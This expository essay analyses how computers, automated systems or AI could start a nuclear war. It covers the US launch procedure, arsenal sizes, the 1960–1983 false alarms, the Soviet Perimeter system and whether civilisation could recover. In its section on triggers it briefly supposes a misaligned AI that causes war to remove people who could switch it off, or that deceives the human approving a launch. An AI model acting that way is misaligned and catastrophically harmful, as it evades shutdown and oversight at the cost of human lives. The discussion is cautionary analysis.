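# Nuclear war started by machines, and whether civilisation could recover from it

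## What a machine-started nuclear war means, and the outcomes to keep apart

A machine-started nuclear war is one that would not have happened without the behaviour of a computer, an automatic weapon or an artificial intelligence (AI). A war would count if a warning system falsely reported an attack and a president responded with nuclear weapons, even though the machine fired nothing itself. No such war has occurred. The worry dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union came to rely on computers to detect each other's missiles, and advances in AI have revived it.

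A machine-started nuclear war would unfold in several steps and could stop at any of them, though people often picture a single event in which the machine fires the missiles and humanity ends. Something triggers an alarm or an attack. A leader, a crew or a device launches. The exchange involves anywhere from one warhead to thousands. Blast, burns and radiation kill people in the first days, and radioactive fallout and hunger kill more over the following months and years. If anyone survives, they rebuild or fail to. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that evidence for one step in a pathway to extinction does not automatically support the rest. This matters here because the evidence is weaker for the later steps. The procedure for launching American missiles is fairly well documented, but nobody has ever observed a civilisation trying to recover from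 a nuclear war.

### Three kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a machine error, such as a failed chip or a software bug that makes a screen show missiles that do not exist. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "pure malfunction" for an AI system that stops working as intended without having acquired the wrong goals. Its example is the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", to which the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave anomalous responses for reasons nobody had anticipated.

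A machine can also do exactly what its builders asked, in circumstances they did not foresee. A system built to retaliate when it detects explosions and loses contact with the capital will also retaliate if an accident produces the same signs. Nothing in the system has broken, and making it more reliable makes the bad outcome more certain. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as successful optimisation becoming the source of failure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* treats malfunction, in a broad sense that includes wrong goals, as a necessary condition for losing control of an AI. Whether the retaliation system counts as malfunctioning then depends on whether "as intended" refers to the written specification or to what the builders really wanted. This matters in practice because a test against the specification would pass this system, even though it would catch a broken one.

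The remaining possibility is an AI that pursues aims of its own, which researchers call misalignment. Such a system might cause a war as a means to another goal, for instance to remove people who could switch it off. It would not have to be conscious or hate anyone. War would have instrumental value for the system if it raised the chance of reaching its goal, whatever that goal was. But Sienicki and Sienicki caution that an incentive in an idealised model does not show that a real system would act on it, much less succeed.

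These triggers call for different safeguards. Independent sensors help when a machine errs, and human judgement helps when a machine follows its rules into a situation they never covered. But a capable AI with its own aims could deceive the human who must approve the launch. To another state, these cases may look identical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Meserole, who argues that de-escalation would be exceedingly difficult if a military AI caused an accident and another state read it as aggression.

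Popular culture has mostly pictured an AI with a will of its own. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its missiles, and the computer joins its Soviet counterpart in using the weapons to force people to obey. Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* (1984), tries to exterminate humanity. The computer in *WarGames* (1983) is closer to a machine that does its job too well. A teenager looking for a games company breaks into a military computer, and a simulated war nearly becomes a real one. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory*, which Barnes & Noble excerpts, Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether such a thing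 could happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after Reagan's question, on 17 September 1984, the government issued NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications, so the film influenced policy on computer break-ins more than policy on missiles.

### How a launch decision works

The American procedure is the best example, because other nuclear states disclose less. It depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and communication links that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing.

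In *All the King's Weapons* (2025), Knight-Boyle, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the United States detects a missile attack. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine almost as soon as a missile leaves the ground. Ground stations pass the data to command centres in Colorado, in Nebraska and at the Pentagon, where warning teams judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts provide an important check against machine error, because they rely on different physics from the satellites and the same fault is unlikely to affect both. But the radars cannot detect a long-range missile until about ten minutes after launch, and a president may decide how to respond before their data arrive.

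If the teams are confident enough, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference, and finally the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president at once. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with a book of prepared strike options and the equipment to transmit an order. The president can pick an option, ask for another or do nothing, and nobody else has to agree. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card. The code proves the president's identity but does not itself unlock any weapon.

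The Pentagon command centre can then send the order out within a minute as a coded message of about 150 characters. Crews compare its authentication codes with codes in their own safes. Land-based missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles can launch after about fifteen. Five two-person crews control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would still go if the other six officers refused. Nobody can recall the missiles once they are in flight.

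The crews at the bottom of this chain can check that an order is authentic, but they have no way to tell whether the attack that prompted it is real. So catching a machine's mistake is left almost entirely to the people at the top, who are themselves looking at the machines' output.

They also have very little time. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Detection, assessment, the conference and the launch itself take up part of that time, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. In his memoirs, which Knight-Boyle quotes, Reagan gave the time as "Six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

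The hurry comes from a policy choice as well as from the speed of missiles. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. The policy appeals because silos are at fixed, known locations, so an enemy who strikes first could destroy the missiles inside them. A president who wants to use those missiles must fire them while the only evidence of an attack is sensor readings. The alternative is to ride out the attack and respond with what remains. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* notes that the Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that American forces could withstand a first strike. Its author, Dumbacher, also describes a middle option, in which the president decides during the attack but orders the military to wait until a set time to carry out the decision. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt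 it.

Critics of prompt launch say this time pressure can turn a false alarm into a war. The United States received several false warnings in the Cold War, and critics argue that if a president had launched in response to one within the thirty minutes, the result would have been global nuclear war. Defenders reply, according to the Congressional Research Service, that a president can always wait, would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack, and deters enemies better with both choices available. They are right that nothing compels a launch, but their confidence depends on the signals looking ambiguous, and a bad enough machine error would look like a clear attack. It also depends on calm conditions, because the same false warning would be far more believable in the middle of a war between nuclear powers.

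It is hard to establish from outside how much AI these systems already use. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report the working assumption that AI is used mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and not for targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 American and Chinese commitment to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans, thinks American planners are probably also using advanced automation in planning, in combining intelligence data or in early warning. She sees false information entering the system as the main danger. Requiring a human to decide does not protect against this, because the human would base the decision on that information.

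### The arsenals

The size of the war a launch could start depends on the weapons ready for use. The nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantling. About 4,012 were deployed on missiles or at bases with aircraft. SIPRI (2026) gives estimates for each country.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile (includes deployed) | Total inventory |
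|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on ballistic missiles at high alert. The table leaves this figure out, but it is the most relevant one for a war that begins with a machine's mistake, because these weapons could be launched within minutes of a false warning. They make up a little over a fifth of the usable stockpile. China still keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so hours or days would pass between an alarm and a launch. This may be changing, as China may have begun to mount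 a small number of warheads in peacetime and is developing an early-warning system.

Warheads vary widely in explosive power, so a count of them is only a rough guide to the destruction they would cause. Dumbacher gives the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs as 16 and 21 kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT equivalent), and current American warheads as 8 to 475 kilotons.

No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. New START, the 2010 agreement that capped the strategic weapons the United States and Russia could deploy, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Its verification procedures ended too, as IPS Noticias reports, and so did the official declarations that outside estimates used to draw on. American officials said that month that they would seek new talks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). SIPRI expects both countries' deployments to rise in the meantime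 (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

### Mass death, collapse and extinction

Discussions of the end of the world tend to blur different outcomes. AI researchers give estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of disaster from AI, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Two people can therefore give the same number for different sets of outcomes.

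Mass death refers only to how many people die. Civilisational collapse is the worldwide failure of government and of industrial food, water and power systems, with people still alive. Extinction is the death of every person. Even a war that killed nine in ten of the roughly eight billion people alive would leave about 800 million, close to the world's population in 1750.

Existential catastrophe is a separate category. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and distinguishes three forms: extinction, a collapse from which nobody ever recovers, and a civilisation that survives but locks itself into a terrible state. Ord's definition leaves room for successors to *Homo sapiens*, as Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* points out, so even human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe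 if something else could fulfil that potential. Philosophers also disagree about when to apply the term. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves examines, among other questions, whether a catastrophe must actually have closed off the future or need only have made a good future much less likely.

Sienicki and Sienicki take a stricter view, arguing that a low estimated chance of recovery expresses uncertainty and does not make a collapse irreversible. They also argue that collapse does not imply extinction. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and some could adapt after the institutions around them had gone. A process that wrecked every government and power grid would therefore cause extinction only if something else killed the people who remained. In a nuclear war, that could be fallout, famine, or the slow failure of populations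 too small to sustain themselves. Each needs its own evidence, because the destruction of cities doesn't show that any of them would happen. Extinction also doesn't require collapse, since something lethal enough could kill everyone first.

Their bookkeeping for this is simple. Let P(C) be the probability of the catastrophe, here a nuclear war, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids every permanent loss given that the war happens. The existential risk that runs through the war is then

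P(C) × (1 − Q).

To use invented numbers, if the chance of war is 10 per cent and Q, the chance of eventually coming through it, is 95 per cent, the existential risk is 0.5 per cent. If Q is only 50 per cent, the risk is 5 per cent, ten times as much. Much of the disagreement about whether nuclear war threatens humanity's future is about Q, and better statistics on false alarms will not resolve it.

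A death toll alone cannot determine Q. Two wars that killed the same number of people could lead to very different futures if only one left the survivors with the knowledge and organisation to start again. A collapse might also last for centuries and still be recoverable, so a failure to rebuild by a particular date would not prove that rebuilding was impossible.

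## Warning computers that reported attacks that were not happening

False alarms are the best-documented step towards a war started by machines, because they have happened many times. Declassified American records cover three of the four best-known cases in detail. The fourth, a Soviet alarm in 1983, is the most famous but the least documented.

### The moon over Greenland, 5 October 1960

The first American radar for spotting long-range missiles was at Thule in Greenland. Four fixed antennas, each about 120 metres wide, sent out two flat fans of radar energy, one above the other. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would cross both as it climbed, and computers would then estimate where it would land. The site began operating on 1 October 1960. Four days later the rising moon set off the highest alarm level at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian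 headquarters in Colorado, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history.

The false alarm happened because the designers had not allowed for pulses strong enough to reach the moon and come back, not because anything had broken. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no points of impact. The timing was also wrong for a missile, since the moon took twenty minutes to pass from the lower fan to the upper one, about half of a missile's entire flight.

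Engineers fixed this by adding a device that changed the receivers' frequency every second and a half. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds to return, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, so it arrived after the frequency had changed, whereas an echo from a missile within range would return in a few hundredths of a second. *BMEWS*, a memoir by a Thule technician (McManus, 1996), describes operators switching the device on whenever the moon was due to rise.

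Later accounts have embellished the story. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the radar reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, a figure missing from Ray's account. McManus writes that NORAD closed the doors of its bunker in Cheyenne Mountain for several hours, but GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the bunker did not open until 1966. Ray's drier account, written within a few years of the event, is probably more reliable, although Ray, an Air Force historian, had little reason to dwell on any panic.

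### A test on the live system, 9 November 1979

By 1979 NORAD's computers combined data from satellites and radars and automatically sent warnings to other command posts. These included posts at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November, software that simulated a Soviet attack for tests somehow fed the live displays. The screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

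Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown. Within a minute, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong. They received some data directly from the satellites and radars, as well as NORAD's processed version, and these sensors were working normally and showed no launches. The Pentagon still called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. Participants judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. *November 9, 1979*, an Air Force history page, reports that the test data lasted three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way.

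Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown wrote within days of the false alarm and had the records, though he also had a reason to reassure Carter.

Popular accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame the false alarm on a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this, reporting that test software had crossed into the live system for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that investigators could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for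 such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test centre, which the GAO priced at $16 million.

### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages apparently began turning some of the zeros into 2s.

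On 28 May one command post's screen showed 2,020 missiles and another's showed 9,000, but only for a few seconds, and nobody raised an alert. A more serious alarm came on 3 June. Hart and Goldwater investigated it for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it from declassified papers. At about 2.25 a.m. in Washington, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes into the alarm, SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down, but at 2.31 the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2.37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles.

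Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended at 2.57, thirty-two minutes after the first reading. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the officer had called it to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* finds this explanation too generous, since NORAD had already reported several times that it saw no attack.

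NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, which recurred on 6 June. SAC's crews started their engines again, even though NORAD was looking for this error, and SAC took seventeen minutes to end its alert. The software check that NORAD had installed after the earlier alarm did not immediately catch the error when it recurred, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

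Some doubt remains about whether the chip was to blame. Stray 2s do not explain the false warning of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the display of six on 6 June, and Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests. The design error is clearer. NORAD had no screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, so its staff could not see the false warnings they were being asked about. NORAD added a screen and stopped using the attack format for routine line checks. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

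A second-hand account by Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, probably describes this alarm. According to Gates, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at 3 a.m. to a call from his military assistant, William Odom, reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A further call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account placed the call in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because 2,200 is the kind of number the fault produced and Odom wrote of monitoring that night's conference call.

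### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the tension of that autumn, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. The computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the glow of rocket engines.

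By his own later account, Petrov took about five minutes to decide, and told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which he knew well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs, and notes that the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. According to Physics Today, ground radars would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, but they showed nothing unusual. This confirmed the judgement Petrov had made without radar evidence.

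### How much an alarm should be believed

In each case one part of the warning system indicated an attack while another part did not. Some arithmetic shows why the disagreement matters so much. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that a satellite system would detect 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the chance of a true alarm by the chance of any alarm:

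P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

Over 100,000 days, there would be about a hundred false alarms for every real attack. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore only about 1 per cent, even though the satellites are very good at detecting attacks.

Now add a radar that performs equally well and fails for unrelated reasons. If it also reports an attack, the chance of a real attack is

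(0.00001 × 0.99²) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99² + 0.99999 × 0.001²) ≈ 0.91

or about 91 per cent. If the radar is working and shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. That is roughly the position the officers were in during 1979 and 1980, and it is why Hart and Goldwater call the combination of infrared satellites and radars a fundamental feature of the system.

The 91 per cent depends on the two systems failing independently. If some of their false alarms have a common cause, such as a shared computer, agreement between them is much weaker evidence of an attack.

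| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance of a real attack when both report one |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

An overlap of one in a hundred would be hard to detect in testing, but it would reduce near-certainty to even odds. In June 1980 the screens in Nebraska and at the Pentagon both showed missiles, but a single device at NORAD fed them both, so the Pentagon's screen added almost no evidence of an attack. The command posts could check the screens against direct sensor feeds, but these were incomplete. They carried data from satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, while data from the radars that watched for land-based missiles went only to NORAD.

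These inputs are invented, and the assumed false-alarm rate may be too low. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. One followed a real Soviet training launch, and none followed an attack. At that rate, about one in 700 warnings serious enough to prompt a conference would signal a real attack.

How likely an attack was before the alarm matters just as much. If a crisis raised that chance to 1 in 100 for the day, a single satellite alarm would imply a 91 per cent chance of attack, the same as two agreeing systems in calm times, even though the sensor would be no more reliable. A leader who believed the alarm would be reasoning correctly from the odds, but it could still be a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds.

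### Luck or design

The American officials who investigated these alarms thought that the system had worked. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to launching a nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics produced false information, but people recognised that it was false and nobody took an irrevocable step. They argued that starting bomber engines was a sensible precaution, because aircraft on the ground would have only minutes to escape, and that many more decisions would have been needed before an attack. Brown drew the same conclusion from the events of 1979, and told Carter in June 1980 that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer data.

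In 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". After the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about false alerts. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the outcome might have been worse if the fault had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been tenser. He also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid asking why the system was built so that such small errors could spread. Bruce Blair, another critic of American launch policy, argues that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching while an attack was still under way.

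The four peaceful outcomes do not show that the risk was low. If every alarm this serious carried a one in ten chance of war, which would be intolerable, all four would still end peacefully about two times in three. How each error came to light is better evidence, and on that the officials have a good case for 1979 and 1980, because direct sensor data contradicted the screens almost at once. The garbled numbers of June 1980 were also easy to disbelieve. The 1979 display was more dangerous because its programmers had designed it to resemble an attack, so the main defence was that the sensors had detected no missiles. Nobody has tested that defence with a sensor failing during a crisis.

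In Petrov's case, Blair believed that Soviet leaders, with a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated if told that an attack had begun. Sceptics reply that Petrov could not launch anything and that the computer automatically sent serious alarms up the chain of command. At least three further levels would have assessed this one. In 1983 the Soviet Union also planned chiefly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. On this view, its leaders would at most have responded to a warning alone by issuing a preliminary command that readied their forces, and they would not have launched any missiles before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

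The sceptics argue persuasively that Petrov was not the only barrier to war. They are less persuasive that the other barriers were certain to hold, because a plan made in peacetime is limited evidence of what frightened leaders would do. Petrov did not know how his superiors would react either, and by calling the alarm false he corrected the error before their reaction was tested.

### If software made the assessment

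In 1980 an officer who doubted what the screen showed could look at the raw sensor data or telephone NORAD. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* discusses what would happen if the screen instead showed an assessment from a sophisticated AI. A call to NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion. A single assessment could also hide disagreement between the sources, which was the most useful fact in the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

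Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, would make false warnings more dangerous. Even crude displays have triggered it. On 6 June 1980, the US Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines because of a screen that had been wrong three days earlier. Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, is closer to the AI case, because its designers took pride in having computers make the assessment instead of people. Stanislav Petrov, who overruled it in 1983, happened to know the software's weaknesses, and few operators would.

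Nathan Orlando, in a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*, goes further and defends human error as a safeguard. Petrov's case gives this view some support. Petrov's reasoning about five missiles was a guess about American strategy, and a more obedient officer might have reported the computer's warning to his superiors without questioning it. But human error can also add to the danger. People decided to test software on the live warning system in 1979, and a person escalated the alarm on 3 June 1980 after the command posts had stopped believing it.

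There is also a good argument for better data processing. Satellites have to distinguish rocket engines from natural sources of infrared light. In 1979, NORAD and the other posts held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, as well as 1,544 routine ones. Software can improve the sorting of such signals. Engineers programmed the Thule radar's computers to ignore the moon, and by July 1961 they had done the same for orbiting debris. In the example above, a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise the chance that a single alarm is real from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. Leaders would then have fewer alarms to judge and better reason to take each one seriously.

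But engineers made those fixes after the failures, to address causes they had already discovered. In 1985 GAO found that false events were still happening. AI faces a further problem, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test it on. Developers would have to rely heavily on simulations. The 1979 alarm was a simulation, and software that had learned from similar scenarios might have identified it with great confidence as an attack.

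The risk from adding software therefore depends on where it is used. A program that filters clouds out of satellite images can reduce false alarms and still leave the radars as a separate check. But if a program merges satellite and radar data into one answer, an error in it can mislead officers about both, unless they can still see what each sensor detected.

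## Perimeter, the Soviet automatic retaliation system, and the promises of human control

Somebody with authority was alive to doubt the machine's warning in each of the Cold War's false alarms, but Soviet engineers also prepared for a war in which nobody would be. They built Perimeter, the best-known "dead hand", which is a system meant to order retaliation after an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut them off. Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”* reports that Sergei Karakayev, who commanded Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed.

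Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a few people. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer, visited its bunkers in the early 1980s. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), he later expressed grave doubts about the systems he had spent his career perfecting. The American analyst Bruce Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, and American officials corroborated important details. David Hoffman wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the system. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, has worked from Soviet documents and Yarynich's writings.

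### The conditions for a launch

Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack before retaliating, so they needed a way to deliver a launch order after the attack. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that in peacetime the equipment is physically unable to carry out such an order, and that several things have to happen before it can.

1. Leaders who suspect an attack send a preliminary command. This connects the channels that carry launch orders, but it does not order a launch. It also authorises a reserve command post to give the order under certain conditions.
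2. Duty officers hurry to a deep bunker, a hardened concrete globe in Hoffman's description, which Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon* quotes.
3. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, list radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
4. The system checks whether it still has contact with the leadership. If it does, the decision stays with the leaders, who can choose not to respond.
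5. If there have been explosions and the contact has gone, the crew can launch command rockets. These fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders directly to the missiles.

American intelligence watched a test of the last step without at first recognising it. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes two Soviet missiles launched forty minutes apart on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to the first missile, at the Kapustin Yar test site. That missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a much larger SS-18, which left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka. In a war, the command rockets would fly for about thirty minutes, and even missiles on trucks would launch without any action by their crews.

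Perimeter's rockets bypass the missile crews, so the officers in the bunker may be the last people who can stop a launch.

### Whether the crew decides anything

Blair and Yarynich both say there were people in the bunker, but they describe the job differently. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. In Yarynich's account, the crew could choose whether to launch. He told Thompson (2009), who profiled the system for *Wired* magazine, that if there were explosions and all communications had failed, the people in the facility "can" launch, stressing the word. He also said that before 1985 Soviet designers had drawn up several systems that needed no people, and that the high command rejected them all.

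Documents support Yarynich's account of the crewless version. Podvig cites Soviet papers from the 1980s that discuss switching on a fully automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the enemy about it. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the same papers show that the system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but says the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the Soviet Union never fielded a crewless version, but much weaker evidence about how freely a crew could have refused to launch.

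Thompson doubted that the choice would mean much. The officer would be alone underground with a checklist and evidence that an enemy had just destroyed the country and everyone he knew, and soldiers are trained to follow checklists. Petrov had reasons to distrust his computer in 1983, but a Perimeter crew would have little to judge by except the system's own readings.

It is harder to establish what runs today. In September 2026 the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Russian Dossier Center published an investigation of Object 1335, a command complex inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Insider summarised their findings in *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*. The reporters worked out from some 2.5 million documents and public records that contractors had bought about 20,000 tonnes of steel for a site with at least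 24 underground chambers. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. The Moscow Times (2020) reported in November 2020 that Vladimir Putin was urging officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems however modern they already were.

The reporters called this a revival of Perimeter. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, accepts that Russia has completed a significant upgrade but argues that the system was never switched off, so it could not have been revived. He sees no sign that the basic principles of Russian command have changed, and regards a command system that can survive an attack as a normal part of running a nuclear force. The American analyst Jeffrey Lewis, cited in Yesina (2026), *Russia has modernised the Perimeter nuclear retaliation system*, attributes the work to Russian worry about growing American capabilities.

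The best evidence for an automatic mode today comes from Russian officers. According to the investigation, a Colonel Andreyev wrote that the facility went on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials, and a retired general, V. G. Khalin, wrote in 2026 that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". This evidence is not conclusive, because a system can have an automatic mode that nobody intends to use, and "automatic" might describe only the relay from command rockets to missiles, which already worked without local crews in 1984.

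### Does a dead hand make war less likely?

The argument for a dead hand is that it eases the pressure to launch on warning. If retaliation is certain either way, a leader can wait to see whether anything explodes. In Thompson's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, Yarynich praises Perimeter for taking "unique responsibility" away from senior politicians and officers. Podvig thinks Soviet forces in general were under no pressure to use their missiles or lose them. According to one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

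I find this a better argument than the word "doomsday" suggests.

A system that waits for explosions before retaliating is in one respect safer than a president who launches on warning. If the false alarm of 1983 happened again and Russia's leaders believed it, they could send the preliminary command and wait. No missiles would land, the sensors would detect no explosions, and the leaders could stand the system down.

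Perimeter could discourage a surprise attack on the Soviet leadership only if the United States knew about it, and the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the Americans. But it could make Soviet leaders less likely to launch in haste whether or not the Americans knew it existed.

The main argument against Perimeter is that once its command rockets have broadcast their orders, nobody can stop the missiles from launching, even if the trigger was false. RAND, the American research institute, lists a false indication of attack by Perimeter as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war, alongside an early-warning false alarm and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia. Podvig reports that the Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but no test could confirm that they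 had met this goal.

As with satellites and radars, requiring several conditions helps only if they fail independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on any day of a crisis the sensors have a 1 in 10,000 chance of falsely registering nuclear explosions, and the link to the leaders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the faults are unrelated, the chance of both on the same day is 1 in 10 million. Now add a 1 in 100,000 chance that a single nuclear weapon explodes in the capital by accident or through terrorism. That explosion would satisfy both conditions, so including it makes a false trigger about 100 times more likely.

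The crew's judgement would matter most in such a case. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident and not retaliated. A crew cut off from those leaders might struggle to tell one explosion from the start of an attack. The system stays dormant in ordinary times because it needs a preliminary command, but leaders would send that command in a crisis, when Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch clearly rose.

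### The proposal for an American version

The United States prepared for the loss of its leaders mainly by giving commanders authority to retaliate in advance. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions were almost the same as Perimeter's, but the American system used less machinery and allowed more officers to act.

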